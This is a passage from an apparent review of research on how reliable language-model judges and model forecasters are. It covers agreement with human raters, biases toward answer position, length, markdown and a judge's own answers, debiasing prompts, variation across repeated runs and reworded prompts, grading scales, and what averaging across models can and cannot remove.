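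When most feedback is valid, a judge can have high overall accuracy even if it accepts most of the invalid feedback. Suppose 90% of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback. The judge is right 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 25% = 88.9% of the time, slightly less than the 90% it would get by accepting everything.

The judge's acceptance rate would also barely change if the feedback became much worse. If the share of valid feedback fell from 90% to 70%, the share the judge accepts would fall only from about 94% to about 90%.

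The 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may catch more errors. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in 13 models used to mark other models' exam answers. The judges tended to be lenient, and even those with high percent agreement with the human markers could give scores far from theirs.

**Essays, biology and safety.** *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared model graders' scores with experts' scores on student essays, biology tasks and attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Giving the model one complete rubric worked best. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria, usually did worse. In several cases the model's scores were at least as close to the experts' as non-experts' scores were, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The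 comparison with non-experts was a small pilot and does not show that the model could replace the experts.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested whether four judges gave the expected verdict after another model had reworded, reformatted or deliberately spoiled a response. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. The judges did better on yes-or-no safety questions than on essays scored from 1 to 6, where accuracy fell as low as 40% after rewording. That measure counts a score one point off as wrong. The judges' essay scores still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the expected scores, and the average error was at most half a point.

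The test was also very small, with 10 to 16 samples per benchmark. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 69% of the violations that the researchers had planted in records of AI agents' work, and the other three judges caught 88%, a difference of three records out of 16. Most of the expected verdicts came from how the researchers had altered the text rather than from human ratings, so the study measures robustness more than agreement with people.

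### Judging forecasts

Unlike most verdicts, a verdict on a forecast can be checked against later events. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models a graph of past values and a forecast, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. A retailer could use such a judge to check millions of demand forecasts before acting on them.

In the main test, half of the 500 forecasts were correct continuations of artificial data. The researchers spoiled the other half by shifting them up or down, changing the trend, adding spikes, or stretching or compressing a repeating pattern. They kept only the worst of the spoiled forecasts, so the errors were meant to be obvious. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged forecasts that are bad with the share of bad forecasts that the judge flags. A perfect score is 1. The best model, Claude 3.7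 Sonnet, scored 0.88, and a human expert scored 0.97.

Models were good at spotting a wrong trend but poor at spotting a stretched or compressed pattern, which the expert found easy. They also struggled to spot when a forecast left out the rise in sales that past promotions had caused, an error that could leave a shop without stock. The newer Claude 4 models did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model judge that catches obvious errors may miss subtle ones, though only one person set the human standard.

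Bhan and colleagues then had models judge 1,000 forecasts of real product sales without seeing the outcomes. The forecasts that the models called unreasonable had errors at least 10% larger than the others, so the judgments gave some information about accuracy. But a 10% difference is modest, and a forecast can look reasonable and still be wrong, for instance if a competitor closes the next day.

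### Predicting the spread of opinion

Most agreement studies compare a judge with a majority or an average, so they do not show whether the judge can predict how divided people are. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge that picks A is counted as correct, just as it would be if 99% preferred A. Someone choosing between two designs for a public website would want to know whether 70% or 99% of people preferred the more popular one.

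The scoring rules for forecasts would also work for judges. A judge could estimate the share of people who prefer A, and researchers could score that estimate against individual votes. For the divided pair, an estimate of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an estimate of 1.0 has 0.30 (lower is better). A test of majority verdicts would give both judges the same score. He and colleagues list building judges that model the whole distribution of human ratings as future work.

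Indirect evidence suggests that models may disagree with one another less than people do. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, agreement among three model judges on 300 items had an alpha of 0.82, compared with 0.69 among three people. A user who relied on agreement among models to estimate agreement among people would underestimate how much people disagree.

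*Framing the Narrative* (2026), which measures political slant, found that model judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. The average correlation was 0.79 between pairs of models and 0.77 between pairs of people. These averages do not show whether the two groups were divided over the same texts. The correlation between the models' median rating and the people's median rating was 0.85, which is higher than both averages, but combining three ratings removes much of the individual noise. If models and people had been measuring exactly the same thing, a standard formula for averaged ratings predicts a correlation of about 0.91, so the models came close to the people's combined view without fully matching it.

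Running one model judge many times is no substitute for asking many people. On MT-Bench, repeated runs of the same judge had alphas of 0.89 to 0.99, far above the agreement between two people. Norman and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's output least random. A more random setting would produce more varied verdicts, but not necessarily on the questions people disagree on.

### Whose error a disagreement is

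When one answer is objectively correct, a mismatch between the judge and the label is usually the judge's error. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with about a third of the 350 labels and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with only about 15, so faulty labels cannot explain most of Llama's mismatches. For a judge as accurate as Claude, a few wrong labels could account for a noticeable part of the disagreement, and confirming this would require checking those items one by one.

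When there is no correct answer and a model judge disagrees with human raters, close agreement among the raters is the best sign that the judge is at fault. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.967, so human noise could explain very little of any disagreement with a model judge. In the study by He and colleagues, the newer judges and two multi-agent systems reached alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68 for content, even on code summaries that all three human raters scored the same.

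Alpha can also exaggerate errors on unanimous items. Some judges had alphas below zero on commit messages where all six raters gave the same score to the explanation of the reason for a change. Most of these messages had similar scores, and with so little variation, even small differences can lower alpha sharply.

Raters can all agree and still be wrong, especially if none of them knows enough to spot the mistake. To look for human errors, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's explanation whenever they disagreed with its verdict. The raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some had probably overlooked something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have had to show raters arguments against verdicts on which they and GPT-4 agreed.

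When people are divided over a matter of taste, a judge that sides with the minority has failed to predict the more popular choice, but neither the judge nor the people are necessarily wrong. The failure still counts against the judge for a company that wants to please most of its users.

When model judges disagree, comparing them with one another cannot show which one is wrong. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five models score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On most measures, two of the judges agreed with commercial models about as well as the commercial models agreed with each other. But one commercial model reported invented facts in responses where no other judge found any. No dental hygienist had graded the responses, so there was no way to tell whether these were false alarms or real problems that the other judges had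 missed.

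## Experiments on judge bias

Agreement figures show how often a model judge and people reach different verdicts, but not why. To find the reason, researchers run bias experiments, in which they change one thing that should not matter, such as the order of two responses, keep the quality of the responses fixed, and check whether the verdict changes.

A judge sometimes changes its verdict when it gets the same prompt again, so these experiments need a control. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice. If a judge changes 4 of 100 verdicts when the prompt is repeated and 15 of 100 when it contains an added cue, they attribute the excess of 11 to the cue. They call a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 per 100. They took their tests from CALM, a 2025 benchmark of twelve judge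 biases, and ran them on two of CALM's original judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five models from 2026.

Keeping quality fixed is easy when the responses themselves don't change, for example when the researcher swaps their order or adds a note that one assistant loves pasta. It is much harder when someone has to rewrite a response to make it longer or angrier, because the rewrite may also make it worse.

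### Position and the swap test

In a swap test, the judge sees the same two responses in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case where the swap changes which response the judge prefers.

Suppose a judge compares 50 pairs of responses in both orders, for 100 comparisons. Each response appears first as often as second, so a judge unaffected by position would pick the first response 50 times. If it picks the first response 60 times, its position bias is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. By this measure, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench had position biases ranging from 0.002 to 0.192.

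The figure of 0.10 does not measure how many verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The judge could have picked first place both times on 10 pairs and second place both times on none. It could also have picked first place both times on 30 pairs and second place both times on 20, in which case every verdict depended on the order.

Averaging a judge's results over both orders removes the average effect of position. Suppose a judge would choose response A 60% of the time if order had no influence, and that being shown first adds 15 percentage points while being shown second subtracts 15. A then wins 75% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second, which averages to 60%.

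However, researchers usually have only one verdict for each order of the two responses. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie, and any real preference the judge had is lost. The responses may be equally good, or the judge may have chosen by position or answered at random.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that the rate of contradictions can sometimes separate position from noise. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, regardless of order, the two verdicts contradict each other with probability

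2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5.

If it ignores the content and picks first place with probability q, the probability is

q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 0.5.

In their test of four older families of open models, Gemma 2 contradicted itself on 78.8% of pairs. Noise of this kind cannot produce a rate above 50%, but a judge that picked the first option 88% of the time would contradict itself about this often. The rates for Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) were below 50%, so their contradictions could come from noise or from a milder position bias.

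Swapping also doubles the number of judge calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests swapping only the closest pairs, where position matters most. *Will the Judge Flip?* uses a judge's internal activations while it reads the pair in one order to predict whether swapping would change its verdict. This method worked better than simpler predictors for all four judges tested, and could be used to choose which pairs need a second call.

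### Length, formatting and tone

People often prefer longer answers too, sometimes with good reason. A test of length bias therefore has to add length without adding content, or compare the judge's choices with people's on the same pairs of answers.

Soumik (2026) did both, in a paper called *Judging the Judges* (not the one by Thakur and colleagues). For 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer into a longer one without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. The style score is calculated the same way for 50 other pairs, each with the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type.

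| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, chance can move a length score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so only the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. As a check, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so even Claude did not simply favour short answers.

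Two readers, one of them Soumik, also compared 30 of the markdown and prose pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. The human sample is tiny, but it suggests that most of these judges choose markdown more often than people do. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics but had no preference in creative writing, which makes sense if formatting helps readers follow technical answers.

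The measured bias also depends on which response is padded. CALM pads only the worse response, so a judge that penalizes padding will look perfectly robust. When Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better response, all five judges from 2026 showed a bias because they too often chose the other response. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, favored padded responses.

The newer judges may not have been wrong. In this test, both responses reach the correct result and the better one is only clearer, so padding it may remove that advantage. The tests of tone have the same problem, and tone swayed the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones. One rewritten arithmetic answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many people would also choose a calmer answer. Newer judges also turned against better responses with invented citations. One of these attributes a remark about a bird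 leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela, and it is reasonable to distrust such an answer.

A statistical control can help when nobody can rewrite the answers. The AlpacaEval leaderboard, for example, publishes estimates of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. But this adjustment can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves for being more complete.

### Self-preference

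In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that the better models were at recognizing their own news summaries, the more they favoured them. But a judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better, and strong models often do write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent scores for the same answers. If the judge gives its answer 9 and the independent score is 8, the bias is one point, whatever score a rival's answer gets.

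Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the mathematics questions, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

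These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. If the judge's answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, it will be right 95% of the time by always picking its own. So a judge can have a high share of deserved votes without being able to tell good answers from bad. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned longer before the verdict.

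Even the 86% may not reflect a preference for the judge's own work. The judge also finds it hard to judge answers to questions it got wrong, so it might have voted for any model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if the judge votes for its own wrong answers with probability 0.50 and for the replacements with probability 0.45, self-preference is only 0.05.

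They reran four earlier studies with this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On summaries like those in the 2024 study, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average vote of 49% and other models' inferior summaries 67%. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgment. A bias remained in other tests. On knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65%, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers.

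Roytburg and colleagues report that the control explains 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. Averaging the reductions in their results, excluding the summaries, gives the same figure. But some reductions exceed 100% because the corrected value is negative, and these offset smaller reductions for models with a real remaining bias. Capping the reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so most of the effect still disappears.

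Other studies compare answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models. They then asked each of the 20 to choose between its own answer and one with nearly the same score, showing each pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of cases. When both answers came from other models, it chose a given one both times in 43.4% of cases. The difference between these rates, 0.307, is its self-preference score. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's answers, and three scored near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229.

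Many of these pairs may not be equal, though. Yang and colleagues treated answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points, but the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. The baseline also averages over many other models' answers, so it corrects for position but not for a judge's general tendency to favor a style that its own answers happen to have.

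The newest models clearly favour their own answers in medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unsigned answers to each question. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

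Because everyone ranks the same answer, its quality cannot explain the gap. But a judge could produce it without recognizing its own work, since a model with a preference for exact doses will include them in its answer and rank answers that contain them higher. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, which suggests that the bias did not come mainly from identifying the author.

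### Related models and familiar text

A judge may also favour answers from models in its own family. Awuni and colleagues had four families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, with no model judging its own text. Comparing Qwen's support for Qwen answers with its support for other families' answers gives a large apparent bias of 0.160, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers.

They therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four model families' answers received more support from their own family's judge, with differences ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for answer length, or for the verdicts of two human raters, barely changed the result.

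Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. A language model can assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, and the judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, since a model may both find clear writing more predictable and rate it higher. An experiment to test the cause would have to vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

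Family preference does not always appear. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings of the same answers and found no significant effect for the Llama, Qwen or Sarvam families.

### Nine debiasing strategies

Soumik's main experiment compared a plain judge prompt with eight other ways of running a judge. The table shows the plain prompt and the four strategies with full results. Each cell gives agreement with the reference labels, first on 400 MT-Bench pairs and then on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The combined strategy uses a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a swap.

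| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.0% / 84.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 60.0% / 74.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 64.0% / 71.9% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 67.2% / 58.5% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |
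| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 82.0% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |
| Calls per verdict | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The combined strategy worked best on MT-Bench for three judges and made little difference for the other two. On LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice. Swapping lowered agreement for every judge there, and the drop was significant for three.

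Ties explain much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but most judges called only 3% to 4% ties with a plain prompt. Swapping the order of the answers turns contradictory verdicts into ties, and some of these match the human labels. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error. Claude is an exception because it already called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, and the combined strategy halved that share while improving its agreement.

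Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy had the highest MT-Bench agreement, at about $0.001 per verdict. Claude with the same strategy cost about $0.015 per verdict and scored 1.5 points lower, well within the margin of error. The tests ran from April to June 2025, so newer judges may benefit from different strategies.

Higher agreement did not always mean less bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. The preference for longer answers increased in four of the five judges, although with 50 pairs some of this may be chance. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

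Another approach is to adjust the ratings afterwards. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method needs no human labels for training, but it cannot remove a bias that most of the judges share.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers written by the same model, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1 on 24%. Later models are less sensitive to position. When Lukassen and colleagues gave old and new judges the same prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond those expected by chance in the two older judges, and at most 6 in any of the five judges from 2026.

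Some fairly recent models are exceptions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped, and for 794 of those pairs, both times it chose whichever summary came second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the first response won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT-4.1-mini result could easily be chance.

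A judge's measured position bias also depends on the test. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o changed at least 21 of every 100 verdicts when the answers were swapped, yet Soumik calls its position bias negligible, at 0.04 or less. Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and required a choice. Soumik used two identical answers and allowed a tie, so a judge could avoid any bias by noticing that they were the same. In Soumik's MT-Bench results, swapping the answers raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, so many of its verdicts did depend on the order.

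Much of the apparent decline in self-preference comes from better measures. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points and Claude-v1 by about 25, but said they could not tell whether this was bias. Raw figures can still be very large. Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report up to 73.3 points for models judging dictionary definitions. Roytburg and colleagues' control removed most of the measured effect in older models without changing the models. Ansari and colleagues tested only current models, so their result shows that self-preference persists, but not whether it has grown or shrunk.

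Progress on position bias may also not carry over to cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text, and found position bias in all eight. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, two of the models, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, also changed 26 and 27 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Qwen3.8-27B itself changed only 6.

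## Repeated runs, reworded prompts and panels of models

The bias experiments used repeated runs only as a control. But most people ask a model for a forecast or a verdict once and act on the answer, so it matters how likely the answer is to change if they run the same model again, reword the prompt, use another grading scale or pick another model. Averaging several answers removes some of this variation, but not the errors that all the answers share.

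### Temperature and repeated runs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, these stay the same at T = 1, become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and become 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the judge answers A every time, even though it gave B a probability of 0.4.

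Two runs of the same prompt can differ even at T = 0. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the server groups requests, can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and one different token can change the rest of the output.

Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?*, from June 2026, measured how much the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, vary across repeated runs. Each judge compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own most common verdict on the same pair, but this rate varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 pairs, while on 8 others it went against its most common verdict more than a fifth of the time.

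The 86% is higher than the rate at which two single runs agree. A judge that picks A 86% of the time gives the same verdict twice in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases. About half the pairs in this study were stable and half were not, so two runs probably agreed around 80% of the time on average. Yagubyan compares the 86% with the 81% agreement between two people on MT-Bench, which is close to this estimate for two runs.

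Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the figures include position bias. At temperature 0, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one pair, GPT-4.1-mini still split 50–50. Rounding could cause that, or the model may have always picked the answer in the same position while the order changed.

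A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was about as repeatable in a small check. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), it judged 82 items twice at temperature 1 and gave the same verdict both times on 71 (87%).

Taking the majority of several runs helps most when the judge has a clear preference. If it picks A 76% of the time, the majority of 11 runs will pick A 97% of the time, but if it picks A 55% of the time, the majority will pick A only 63% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, three runs were enough to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time, and 11 runs were enough for 95%. On the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 runs did not reach 95%, and a tie may be the fairest verdict on some of those.

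Someone who wants a precise average score for a whole system often gains more from new questions than from repeated runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which is about tests of computer code, gives a formula that also fits judges' scores:

variance of the average score = (B + W/R) / N

Here N is the number of questions, R is the number of runs per question, B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs on the same question. When Yagubyan's judges gave single answers scores from 1 to 10, B made up 55% of the total variance and W 45%. Unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of the average by 45%, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 50%. This assumes the questions are a sample from a larger set. If only these particular questions matter, B does not add to the error, and repeats are the only way to reduce the noise.

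### How much forecasts vary between runs

Most model forecasters give similar probabilities when asked the same question again. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a program that used GPT-5.4 made five forecasts for each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 4.1 percentage points and was below 10 points on about 95% of the questions. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times for a survey of chief financial officers. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses and 4% was between runs.

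But the median spread between runs can be small even when some forecasts vary widely. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had four models predict whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. For every model, the median standard deviation across six runs was about 2 points, yet DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials. Small models can also be inconsistent. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts moved by 0.06 on average between two runs, although each forecast was already the median of five samples.

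The outcomes of the Polymarket questions and the cancer trials were already known when the models were tested. A model that learned an outcome in training or looks it up will tend to repeat it, so forecasts of open questions may vary more.

Noise between runs raises the expected Brier score by its variance. A standard deviation of 0.041 adds only about 0.0017, and averaging five runs removes four fifths of that. The benefit is much larger for an erratic forecaster. If a model gives a probability of 0 in half its runs and 1 in the other half, a single run scores 0.50 on average, while the average of many runs scores 0.25. This may explain why, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the median of five samples generally beat a single sample on 965 questions and changed the ranking of some models.

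### Reworded prompts

Yagubyan also reworded the judge prompt without changing its meaning and ran both versions 20 times on ten of the pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%). Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the test had no control that ran the same prompt in two separate batches of 20. If a judge picks A 55% of the time, two such batches will have opposite majorities about 29% of the time.

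*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled test of forecasting prompts. It compared a plain prompt that asked for a probability with 37 variations. Some added a reasoning method, such as starting from the base rate (how often similar events happen). Others offered the model a tip or told it to take a deep breath. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 ForecastBench questions with each prompt at temperature 0. The questions resolved in December 2024, after all four models' training cutoffs.

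In the main analysis, none of the 37 prompt variations significantly improved the Brier score, and two made it worse. Asking the model to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, worsened the score by 0.030. Asking it to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one worsened the score by 0.033. A simpler test, which didn't account for the same questions and models appearing repeatedly, found small improvements of 0.015 to 0.019 for three prompts, two of them about base rates.

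Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the most promising ones, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again no prompt significantly improved the score, and only one, written by superforecasters, significantly worsened it, by 0.023. That prompt has the model estimate the odds of the event if various related events happen, and models are known to be weak at conditional questions.

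The two harmful prompts in the first round made forecasts more extreme. Forecasts were on average 13 percentage points from 50% with the plain prompt, 17 with the propose-and-select prompt and 20 with the Bayesian prompt. But extremeness cannot fully explain the harm, because asking for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts about as far from 50% as the propose-and-select prompt did, without making them worse.

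Changing a prompt can alter many individual forecasts while barely affecting the average score. Even when the change only added an instruction to reread the question, the change in Brier score had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions. For forecasts near 0.5, that corresponds to moving the probability by about 9 percentage points. A user with one important question therefore has reason to try several wordings, although no wording is reliably best. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

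### Grading scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the scale a judge uses matters when scores can be converted from one scale to another, as 4 out of 5 can to 80 out of 100. Six models and 12 graduate students each scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed.

The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This measure of agreement reaches 1 only if the scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater consistently gives higher scores than the other.

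This is weak evidence that 0–5 is better in general. On the 25 MT-Bench items, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, and on sentence similarity it was highest on 0–100. Much of the overall drop on 0–10 also seems to come from the six male raters. Their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while the six women's fell from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale, so a few people who used it in their own way could explain much of the result.

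The models were not fully consistent across scales. After conversion to a common range, a model's scores for the same item on the three scales had an average agreement of 0.96 on moral choices but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. For the small model Mistral 7B, the MT-Bench figure was 0.48. Part of this inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran at temperature 1, but the comparison includes no repeats on the same scale to show how much.

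### Repeatable but wrong

The clearest example of a model that judges consistently but poorly comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a September 2026 study of two small models that run on a local computer. Both models and nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. The responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. The nine people agreed almost perfectly with one another.

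| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama's scores were more repeatable than the other judge's but less accurate. The study doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low setting alone could have produced the identical scores. The same may be true of Norman and colleagues' test-retest results.

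Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but doesn't necessarily make them better. When Li, Zhao and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1, its agreement with people on the 0–5 scale stayed between 0.74 and 0.77.

Noise does limit validity, however. The correlation between a judge's scores and the true quality of the responses cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. In Yagubyan's study, single scores from GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.575, so their correlation with true quality could be at most 0.76. For the two local judges the limit was close to 1, but their correlations with the human scores were far below it.

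### What averaging removes

Suppose n raters or forecasters make errors of equal variance, and any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². This simplifies to

variance of the average error = variance of one error × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 10 raters | Unlimited raters |
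|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten models leaves 64% of a single model's variance, and no number of models can bring it below 60%. Going from three models to ten removes less variance than going from one to three. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the raters share. If every judge scores essays one point too low on average, the panel's scores will also be one point too low on average.

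Repeated runs of one model differ only in their random draws. Averaging them reduces the noise between runs, but not the errors that come from the model's training or from how it interprets the prompt. Rewording the prompt can vary the interpretation too. Only a different model might vary the errors that come from training, and even then the two models may share much of their training data.

### Crowds of model forecasters

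The best-known test of a model crowd is *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which compared the median answer of 12 models with the forecasts of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a three-month tournament. According to the preprint, the models had no search access so that the test would isolate the effect of combining them. The model crowd beat a no-information benchmark, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the human crowd's. However, the study's equivalence margin was far too wide to establish parity (discussed in the section on backtests).

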